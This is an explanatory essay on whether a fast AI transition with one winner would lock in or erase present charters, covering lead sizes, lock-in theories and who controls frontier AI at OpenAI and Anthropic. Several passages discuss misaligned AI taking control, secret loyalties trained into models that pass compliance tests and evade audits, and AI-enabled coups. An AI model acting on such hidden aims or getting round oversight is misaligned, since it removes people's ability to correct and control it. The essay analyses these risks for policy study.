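# Would a fast AI transition with one winner lock in present values and commitments, or wipe them away?

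## What it means for a present arrangement to survive a fast transition with one winner

A fast AI transition is a hypothetical period, lasting months or at most a few years, in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who study the long-term effects of AI call this period the takeoff. The transition is unipolar if one company, state or AI system comes out of it far stronger than everyone else, and multipolar if several actors come out comparably strong. Some writers expect the winner of a unipolar transition to fix its present values and promises in place for a very long time. Others expect a change so large that the charters, laws, property claims and promises of the earlier world stop mattering. This disagreement bears on whether it is worthwhile to draft a charter carefully today.

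### A company charter as the test case

Suppose the founders of an AI company have written a charter promising to use their technology for everyone's benefit and to help any careful competitor that gets close to the goal before they do. The company then builds superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field, eighteen months before anyone else. Its competitors also have charters, and the company operates under a national constitution. What happens to all these documents?

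In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, commits itself to using any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human) "for the benefit of all", and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. In April 2026 the company's chief executive published a new list of five principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the opposition to concentrated power but does not repeat the promise to step aside. The closest it comes is to say that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts before proceeding. Altman also expects the operating principles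 to change, and promises to be open about when and why. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift of focus since 2018 towards social and economic questions. None of this revokes the old promise, but a commitment can evidently lose prominence well before any transition tests it.

In the imagined case, the winning company's directors might instruct their AI to carry out the company's charter, which would then govern far more of the world than its drafters had in mind. They might also leave the charter in place but not follow it. Or the AI systems might turn out to pursue aims that nobody wrote down, leaving the directors with no control. The competitors' charters would matter less, because they bind companies whose decisions no longer have much effect. Courts may sit and elections may take place under the national constitution as before, but only for as long as the controller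 permits it. The controller is the person, group or AI system that can in fact direct the winning AI, regardless of what the formal documents provide.

An arrangement (any value, charter, law, property claim or promise in force before the transition) counts as surviving if it continues to shape what people and AI systems do. If the transition ends its effect, that is a reset, even if the document recording it still exists.

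### From a lead to a world order

The usual threshold for a winner is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, adds that the threshold depends on the actor's situation, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The entry also says that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because domination may require safety from present and future attacks. A company whose AI could shut down every power grid would not qualify if the army could seize its data centres in an afternoon. Whether an eighteen-month lead would let that company reach the threshold depends on how fast the lead grows.

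An actor with a decisive advantage could decline to use it. If it does use it, the likely result is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this agency as able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Even a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

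The term "singleton" covers much more than tyranny. Bostrom's possible examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that everyone has adopted and that enforces itself. A singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could set its aims. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed. So knowing that the company in the example has become a singleton is not enough to tell whether the old constitution still operates inside it.

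Bostrom also suggests that a singleton, once formed, might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developed far enough to prevent internal challengers from emerging. It would already be free of the external pressures that now correct failing states. Today a country with ruinous institutions may lose ground to competitors or be invaded, its people may leave, and reformers can cite more successful societies nearby as examples. Bostrom lists these as protections that a bad singleton would lack. Their absence would also shelter a good charter from outside pressure, so we can infer little from a singleton's stability about whether the outcome is welcome.

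### Three accounts of lock-in

This sort of permanence is called lock-in, but the main users of the term disagree on what it means. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. His test for lock-in is whether key aspects of civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change" (quoted in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023, *AGI and Lock-in*).

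Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject that test because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. If engineers build an AI to dislike amending a constitution, it is unclear whether amendment is an option for that AI. They propose instead that a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. These probabilities are those a very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, so a forecaster's confidence alone doesn't make a feature locked in.

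The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) takes a third position in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He calls the uncertainty definition the best he knows, but finds the term itself awkward and prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence. An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is in expectation. The state of the world can still change. For example, he thinks that whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence might matter for the very long run, even if either country's system of government later changed dramatically.

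The accounts differ on the case of a ruler with secure power over the whole world who enforces a constitution she wrote herself. She could repeal it with a single order but never will, because she likes it and has arranged her life so that nobody argues with her. A well-informed observer would put the chance of repeal at one in a thousand. On Ord's test, whether this is lock-in depends on whose abilities count, because change is nearly impossible for her subjects but easy for her. On the uncertainty test, lock-in has happened, provided the constitution's long-run fate was open before she took power. MacAskill also includes such cases. He regards people who could change course but won't as among the central scenarios, and he would rather use another term because "lock-in" suggests that change is impossible.

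The uncertainty definition is the most useful of the three for judging what will happen to a charter, because that judgment is a forecast. An acknowledged drawback is that it treats a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions in the same way as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to argument. It also counts a permanent reset as a lock-in of the charter's absence, because an event after which the charter will almost certainly never matter again reduces uncertainty just as much as an event that secures it.

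### Do effects fade or last?

The washing-out view holds that the effects of an action fade with time until they make no predictable difference. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), who argue against this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, describe it as the claim that present actions do alter the distant future, but in ways nobody can foresee, so the expected difference between one choice and another decays. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, defends a strong version, on which nobody can justifiably believe that an action available today will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. The general idea has a good deal of historical support, since rulers have tried many times to fix their values in place, and successors, rivals and inventions have kept undoing their work. The risk of ending also compounds over time. An arrangement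 with a 10% risk of ending in each century has about a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a one in 38,000 chance of lasting ten thousand.

On the lock-in view, the risk of an arrangement ending need not stay at 10% a century. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. Past rulers died, could not determine what their heirs would value and faced competitors abroad, and advanced AI might remove each of those limits. A winner also would not need permanent security at the start. A government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty, a process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. If the risk starts at 10% a century and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance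 in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines lock-in as entering a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and puts the chance of lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction.

The two views differ mostly on whether the yearly risk of disruption would fall towards zero under a winner with advanced AI. The historical record is weaker evidence on this than it looks, because every past regime relied on mortal officials and had foreign neighbours. The case for lock-in is also incomplete. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that extreme stability is feasible, and they allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could not later revise. The answer also depends on the time scale,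 since a promise could be kept for eighty years even if everything Schwitzgebel argues about the next billion years is true.

### Whose arrangements would last

Even if the lock-in view is right that the winner's arrangements would persist, it doesn't follow that present arrangements in general would. Suppose ten companies have incompatible charters, and one company wins and has its AI enforce its own charter permanently. Lock-in is then complete, but the other nine charters are gone.

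A transition could lead to a stable state without preserving present arrangements. Greaves and MacAskill define a persistent state as a set of possible conditions of the world such that, once the world is in the set, it can be expected to stay there for an extremely long time. There may be many such sets that the world could settle into. In one of their scenarios, an authoritarian leader who is first to superintelligence suppresses every competing ideology and passes power to an AI with the same goals. This outcome would be very stable, but it would end nearly every political arrangement outside the leader's own, quite possibly including the laws under which the leader came to power.

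MacAskill's hopeful example is the founders of the United States, who he thinks may turn out to have shaped the very long run. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have lasted, in modified but recognisable form, for over 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on the same ideas, the founders' influence could continue indefinitely. But this depends on the United States winning and on the people in charge at the time still wanting those ideas. Other constitutions would have no such influence unless the winner decided to make room for them.

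A singleton can contain great internal variety, so one whose charter protects local self-government could preserve thousands of arrangements that it doesn't share. Others might last because the controller has no reason to interfere. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay addressed to animal advocates, argues instead that the only plausible futures are one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligence makes the world radically strange. It rules out a middle ground in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming carries on. The argument is fairly convincing for practices that exist because they are currently the cheapest way to get something. It is less convincing for values and laws that a controller might enforce for their own sake, since a world full of digital minds and space probes could still operate under an old constitution if the controller wanted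 it to.

So each present value or commitment needs its own assessment, and five questions are enough for this. They are best taken in order, because an unfavourable answer to an early one often makes the later ones irrelevant, although an arrangement can still survive if the winner tolerates it or is indifferent to it.

1. **Does one actor win?** A company can be first and still have to bargain with governments and competitors. Its charter then depends on what they will accept.
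2. **Does the winner's controller hold the arrangement?** The directors who signed the charter may not be the people giving the orders by then, and the AI systems may not be taking orders from anyone.
3. **Can AI carry the arrangement faithfully?** "Benefit everyone" has to keep its meaning through new situations and many generations of software.
4. **Can anyone remove the winner?** If a rebellion, a foreign power or a disaster can end its rule, whatever depends on its protection is exposed too.
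5. **Would the winner keep the arrangement?** A controller that nobody can remove is also one that nobody can force to honour a promise, so the charter lasts only if the controller goes on choosing it.

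## Judging whether a small lead becomes a decisive one

The company in the earlier example built superintelligence eighteen months before anyone else. Whether that makes it the only winner depends mostly on how much progress it can make in that time and whether anyone outside the company can interrupt it.

### What a lead in months is worth

As an illustration, suppose two projects follow the same growth path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, and the follower can still compete. If capability doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^6, or 64. In general, a lead of L months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D) when capability doubles every D months.

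In both cases the follower reaches the leader's present level six months later, unless the leader uses that time to stop it. If progress hits a ceiling, the 64-fold gap closes within six months. A fast takeoff therefore gives the leader a large but brief advantage, which becomes decisive only if the leader uses it to do something lasting.

The gap behaves differently if growth itself speeds up. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. With the projects still six months apart, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4 at month 12, 2.8 at month 21 and about 17 less than two weeks before month 24. (Real limits would have to intervene by then, since the doublings would soon take no time at all.)

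In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff could make a small lead decisive. In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and a fast takeoff could begin and end within that time. Even a rival whose own takeoff had already started might be far less capable when the front-runner reached superintelligence. Bostrom says the gap also depends on other factors, including how easily ideas spread and whether governments regulate or confiscate the winnings. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises the chapter.

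According to the notes, an AI program could outperform the rest of humanity combined without making anyone dominant, if its copies work for many different customers.

### Could one project outgrow the world?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the same reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread because an inventor gains more by selling or leasing an invention widely than by hoarding it. He also argued that a small group with a technical edge does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the edge outweighs the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

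That 10,000-fold gain would turn $1 billion into $10 trillion, which Christiano called a modest fraction of total output. A 1,000-fold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. How demanding this is depends again on speed. Growing 10,000-fold takes a little over thirteen doublings, which is more than thirteen years at one doubling a year and just over thirteen months at one a month. It also depends on starting size, since a project with $100 billion needs only a hundredfold gain to reach $10 trillion. But outgrowing the world as it stood at the start isn't enough if a rival a few months behind is doing the same.

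The commenter diegocaleiro replied that the 10,000-fold requirement was too strong. A project might need to overpower only a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It might also steal wealth faster than the world economy creates it.

Christiano answered that theft helps only a project that is better at theft than everyone else. He thought AI looked more suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He considered an economically dominant firm much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to plunder the world without serious repercussions. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do well in all-out conflict against an unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

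Christiano took a sudden revaluation of resources more seriously. If AI research capacity abruptly went from a minor asset to nearly the only one that counted, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. The change would have to be quick and unexpected, or other people would buy up the same asset first. He therefore agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, but he doubted that progress would be so fast and so unexpected.

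### Three conditions, and the obstacle facing a private company

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, considers how the first AGI project might become a de facto world government. The leading project's power depends on how far three conditions hold:

1. **Progress is fast.** The faster it is, the more a given lead in months is worth.
2. **Progress is sustained.** If it stalls soon after human level, competitors catch up before the leader has anything they can't match.
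3. **The project can do it without outside parties.** A project that needs another country's chips or machinery has to keep that country's consent.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives some support for the first condition. It combines growth in training compute, better algorithms and improvements made after the main training run, and finds that the best models were improving as if training compute grew more than thirtyfold a year. At exactly thirtyfold, a six-month lead equals a factor of about 5.5 in effective compute, though effective compute is an input to AI and not a measure of power over anyone. The paper gives less support for the second condition in some fields, because it expects less explosive progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development, than in mathematics or computer science.

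Forethought argues that we cannot rule out, on present evidence, that all three conditions will hold, though it doesn't predict that they will. If all three did hold, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

A private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take control by force or threaten to. The home government may therefore be a more immediate threat to the charter in the example than any competitor.

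This protection works only if officials notice in time. In Bostrom's account, authorities may easily watch a very large project but struggle to trace a small one designed to be secret. They may also overlook the danger if firms and academics resist having their research treated as dangerous. An intervention that takes a government six months to organise may come too late if capability is doubling every month.

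### Why a technical lead might not be enough

Sceptics can cite many wars in which a large advantage did not prove decisive. The United States had an economy more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's and far better weapons, but it withdrew in 2021 and left the country to the Taliban. Most wars are limited, meaning the stronger side commits only part of its resources to a particular political aim, so the outcome depends heavily on political will. Even a crushing victory can leave the loser's government in place. In 1991 a coalition with much better technology defeated Iraq's large army in a ground campaign of about a hundred hours, but Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for twelve more years.

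These cases are evidence that technical superiority does not easily lead to world domination. They are weaker evidence about a leader whose AI could also staff an occupation, since the United States lost in Afghanistan partly because its presence there was hard to sustain. The reading group argued over an older case, in which a few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Some participants pointed out that disease and local rebels had helped the invaders decisively. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that an AI could recruit human factions in the same way.

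Rivals can also copy the leader. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) considers neither side likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, since Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months and at a fraction of the cost. He compares this to the American nuclear monopoly, which many of the bomb's developers expected to last but which ended after four years. The comparison is useful but limited, because four years would be a very long time in a fast takeoff and because the United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme by force. As one member of the reading group noted, it is doubtful that the United States could have done so, since the Soviet Union had already recovered from enormous losses in 1941 and 1942.

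Software may be easier to copy than a bomb. A reading-group member called Larks asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't run it. One answer was that the code might be specific to the leader's computers, and another was that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing.

Other countries could also copy the leading state's AI openly, by threatening war or threatening to withhold essential components for chip manufacturing until it gave them access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). Forethought thinks such threats are less likely to succeed against a coalition of governments, which would have more hard power, fewer potential adversaries and possibly control of the whole chip supply chain. Threats also have to come early, because a rival has little left to threaten a leader with once that leader can make its own chips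 and defend itself against missiles.

### How large the leads are in late 2026

The easiest lead to measure is the one that proprietary models hold over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were also roughly two to six months behind at launch.

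Other measurements give similar gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Open models double faster, every 3.9 months, and would catch up in about eleven months if both trends held. The lag is longer for hacking, which matters more in a conflict. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model only matches the scores that the best closed models reached half a year or more earlier.

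The front-runners are also close to one another. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model scored 53 on the firm's intelligence index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model above the lighter Flash class had scored 30.

These figures cover only models that developers have released or announced, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The future size of leads depends more on what happens inside the laboratories, above all on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

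Google has given two accounts of AI's role in its own development. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were automated with humans still involved. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, by 30 November Google DeepMind was attributing Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, and its AI agents already controlled part of the computing resources used to develop the next models. Both accounts could be true if AI contributes to each new model without yet speeding up research overall, or if the pace changed during the autumn.

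The evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, where the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

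Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, perhaps ten times as fast, to produce this result, because computing power for experiments also limits progress and new ideas get harder to find. If better models then speed up the researchers further, a simple extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, gives superintelligence within a year. Even so, it makes the first of Forethought's conditions look much more plausible than when Drexel wrote in June.

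Fast progress at one company widens its lead only if others don't match it. A developer moving at twice its rival's pace gains a month of lead every month, so a three-month lead grows to fifteen months after a year. If the rival speeds up equally, the lead stops growing, although each month of it represents more progress. In December 2026 the public figures show leads of a few months and no developer near a decisive advantage. They can't show whether one developer has begun to pull away in private.

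### Signs that a lead is widening or narrowing

| What to watch | Widening lead | Narrowing lead |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest rival's lag | It grows from one release to the next | It shrinks from one release to the next |
| The pace of research | One developer speeds up alone | Several speed up together |
| The leader's best models | The leader keeps them for its own research | The leader sells access soon after building them |
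| Methods and weights | Secrecy and security hold | Rivals steal them, or hire people who know them |
| Chips and machinery | The leader or its allies control the supply | Another state can cut off something essential |
| Governments | The home government shields the project | Governments force it to share access |

Secrecy about methods is already visible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid accelerating other developers. Competitors and governments now know that a speed-up is under way, which makes Christiano's surprise revaluation less likely, but they know much less about how to reproduce the speed-up.

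A developer's decision to stop selling its best models would be a stronger signal, because it would probably mean the developer expects to gain more from using them itself. Outsiders could easily misread the decision, because rivals would appear to be catching up with the models on sale while the leader pulled further ahead in private. KatjaGrace expects either selling or hoarding to be obviously better once the situation arises. As long as selling is better, customers and competitors share in the leader's progress.

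## Finding out who controls the winning AI and what they are committed to

Even if the company in the example pulls away from its rivals, its chief executive, directors and investors may want different things, and its AI systems may have learned aims that none of them share. What happens to the charter depends on which of these people or systems can direct the winning AI, and on what that controller is committed to.

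### Six possible controllers

Suppose an AI company's charter promises to share the benefits of AI with everyone, outside investors own 40% of the company, and the national constitution guarantees elections every four years. How well each of these arrangements fared would depend on who controlled the winning AI.

| Controller | What would probably carry over | What would probably not |
|---|---|---|
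| Chief executive | Whatever he or she personally values, which may include parts of the charter | The board's powers, shareholder votes and any clause that limits the chief executive |
| Board of directors | The charter, as the directors interpret it | Rival companies' charters, and laws that conflict with the mission |
| Largest shareholders | The 40% stake and other claims on profits | Promises to share benefits, where they reduce returns |
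| Home government | National law, including elections if the officials in charge want them | The company's charter and foreign countries' laws |
| Hidden faction | The faction's private aims | Public commitments, once the faction no longer needs them as cover |
| Misaligned AI | The AI's own goals | Nearly all human arrangements, including the winner's charter |

The government row covers very different cases. A president who directs the AI alone could cancel the elections, and in that respect is more like a chief executive than a legislature. Forethought prefers a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, partly because the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It estimates that going from one person in charge to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one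 more. But that last step matters a great deal to anyone whose religion or legal tradition exists only outside the coalition.

Control can also change hands during the takeoff. Forethought expects the home government to intervene if a private company gets close to AGI first, which would lead to a government project anyway, but one built hastily and without foreign partners. The officials running it would have no obligation to follow the company's charter.

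### How a chief executive could override the board

Forethought starts by assuming that developers can align AGI, meaning get it to pursue the aims they intend. Every AGI project must then decide what to align it to. This would probably be a constitution or model specification, a document describing how the AI should behave. Someone must also have the final say when the document is unclear or needs changing. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and, through it, the later systems the project builds.

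Forethought expects AGI in a private company to follow either the chief executive or the company's formal governance by default. If it follows the chief executive, the result would probably be autocracy. If it follows formal governance, the chief executive could still outwit the directors, collude with them and the largest shareholders, or start ignoring them once AGI exists. Even if none of this happens, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small fraction of society. Forethought's conclusions about governance are tentative, but it considers autocracy at least a major risk under formal governance too.

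A chief executive can't easily ignore the board today because other people carry out its decisions. If directors dismiss him, security staff close his account, banks stop accepting his signature and engineers take instructions from his successor. If AI systems do all these jobs, the dismissal works only if they recognise it. If they take orders from whoever holds the chief executive's credentials, he can remain in control after the board dismisses him, as long as he still has those credentials.

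OpenAI's board lost a contest with its chief executive even though he had no advanced AI on his side. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how the directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The case is good evidence that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to keep him out. It is weaker evidence that a chief executive could prevail alone, because Altman needed his employees' support. A company that could replace its staff with AI would have less reason to fear a revolt. That might help a board against a popular chief executive, or a chief executive against staff who sided with the board.

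Four powers are a better guide to who controls the AI than an organisation chart: approving a training run, changing the model's instructions, using versions without the usual restrictions, and switching off the computers. If one person can do all four without anyone else's approval, that person is probably the controller, even if the charter gives control to someone else.

### Open and hidden loyalties

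In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. Coups have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, any of whom could refuse. A group with AI that can do their work no longer needs their consent. The paper identifies three main sources of risk: AI systems loyal to individual leaders, loyalties secretly built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

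If a head of state openly requires military AI to obey him personally, legislators and officers can object before the systems go into service. They might insist that the AI follow the law and refuse illegal orders, as a soldier should. If they fail, the constitution will depend on the leader's wishes from then on.

Hidden loyalties make a charter's fate even harder to predict. A person or faction with enough access to a model's training might make it serve their private interest while it appeared to follow its published specification. The directors would still believe in the charter, the AI would pass ordinary tests of compliance with it, and the charter would have real influence on events until those behind the hidden loyalty were strong enough to drop it. If the model also helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

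Insiders would struggle to do this in a well-run laboratory, since they would have to get past colleagues, access logs and audits, and each additional conspirator might talk. The paper recommends technical audits for secret loyalties, wider access to powerful capabilities, and rules, binding on an organisation's leaders as well, against helping with coups. The audits would have to start early, because once a company relies on its AI to inspect its AI, a compromised model could help hide its own loyalty.

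### OpenAI's Charter, restructuring and new principles

OpenAI's Charter has no procedure for amendment and gives nobody the job of enforcing it. In it, OpenAI states that its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is normally a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, but humanity has no representative who could sue OpenAI over this one. OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI, but it would work out the specifics case by case, and the Charter provides no neutral judge of whether a rival is careful enough or close enough.

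In practice, the company's leaders can change its commitments by publishing new ones. Altman issued the April 2026 principles under his own name. They omit the Charter's clause about stepping aside for a safer project, which Euronews (2026) took to mean that OpenAI will no longer do so. The legal position is less clear, because OpenAI kept the Charter, including that clause, on its website after publishing the new principles. If a rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI's directors could cite either document.

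The new principles also suggest which commitments OpenAI would relax. Altman is quite confident that universal prosperity will remain important, but he can imagine periods in which OpenAI has to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience. A fast takeoff would be an obvious candidate. If these principles are a reliable guide, the promise of shared wealth will probably outlast the promise of broad access to the technology.

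The company's structure has changed as well. OpenAI's earlier statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented two features as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome: the Charter clause about assisting others, and a cap on shareholders' returns, so that the company would have no incentive to capture value without limit. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' interests. The company's latest list of principles also leaves out the Charter clause.

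OpenAI's restructuring left ways to enforce its mission. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also negotiated conditions, including one that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The mission therefore has more legal support than the Charter, but that support depends on officials who may have little time to act in a fast takeoff.

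The wording of OpenAI's mission has changed too. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the removal of the word "safely" with the move to a for-profit structure. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version cut almost everything except a sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Almost any controller could claim to be following that sentence, so it could easily survive a transition, but we would learn little from its survival about how the controller was behaving.

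### Anthropic's trust after the public offering

Anthropic has divided control among more groups. Anthropic (2026) describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body meant to help it achieve its public benefit mission. When the company went public on 19 November 2026, the trust kept the power to elect a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. People who bought ordinary shares that day got a claim on the profits but very little control.

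The trust fills four of the board's seven seats and the founders can fill the other three, so on paper the trust can outvote the founders. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a report in the Swiss business press, adds that the trust can stop some company decisions.

One of the trust's four seats is an important exception, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. If the trust chooses a director for that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of employees. This director would have the deciding vote if the founders' three directors opposed the trust's other three. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic has put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. So in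 the kind of conflict for which the trust exists, employees might make the final decision, much as they did informally at OpenAI in 2023.

It is harder to establish who can amend the trust itself. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), shortly before the offering, converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Any mechanism for dissolving the trust would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which is not public. loops presumes that some large majority of shareholders can dissolve the trust. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a few appointments could change the trust's outlook without any amendment.

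Anthropic has already changed its founding documents more than once. It amended its certificate of incorporation weeks before loops wrote in October, and the offering gave the founders special voting rights. Once most of the founders have left and their special shares have lapsed, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which will make a sudden takeover harder. KSL reports that even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

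Those provisions protect directors from investor lawsuits for putting safety ahead of profit, but they do little to hold directors to the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting that purpose. The public that is supposed to benefit cannot, even if the winning company fails everyone except its shareholders.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

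Anthropic also has a document addressed to the AI itself, the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The constitution describes the character and priorities the company wants the model to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It replaced a much shorter set of principles from 2023. Anthropic collects comments from Claude models but alone decides on amendments, and it expects to revise the text as its understanding improves.

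One of Anthropic's firmest rules for Claude is never to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, even if Anthropic asks. If training has worked, the chief executive of a winning company could not use Claude to abolish elections just by ordering it to.

The same document gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say on safety. Claude may object openly, but it should not undermine legitimate human oversight, including the company's ability to retrain it, or resist through deception or sabotage. The rule against seizing power protects much better against an order to break it than against a harmful change to the rule itself, because whoever controls the official processes can, in principle, rewrite the rule and train the next model on the new version.

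Anthropic has a good reason for this arrangement. If training gave Claude mistaken values, a model that resisted correction would be dangerous, and nobody can yet tell reliably when training has gone wrong. But this makes the constitution's future depend on the trust, the founders and the nominating committee. The constitution tells Claude to withdraw its cooperation from people who have stolen the model or are bypassing the official processes. That helps only if Claude can distinguish these people from legitimate executives who are acting quickly.

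The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it. This limitation is important for judging a fast takeoff, because a company that stops selling its best systems and uses them mainly for its own research might be relying on models that the constitution does not cover.

### The White House Accord

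On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The pact also mentions possible future laws or regulations. President Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding".

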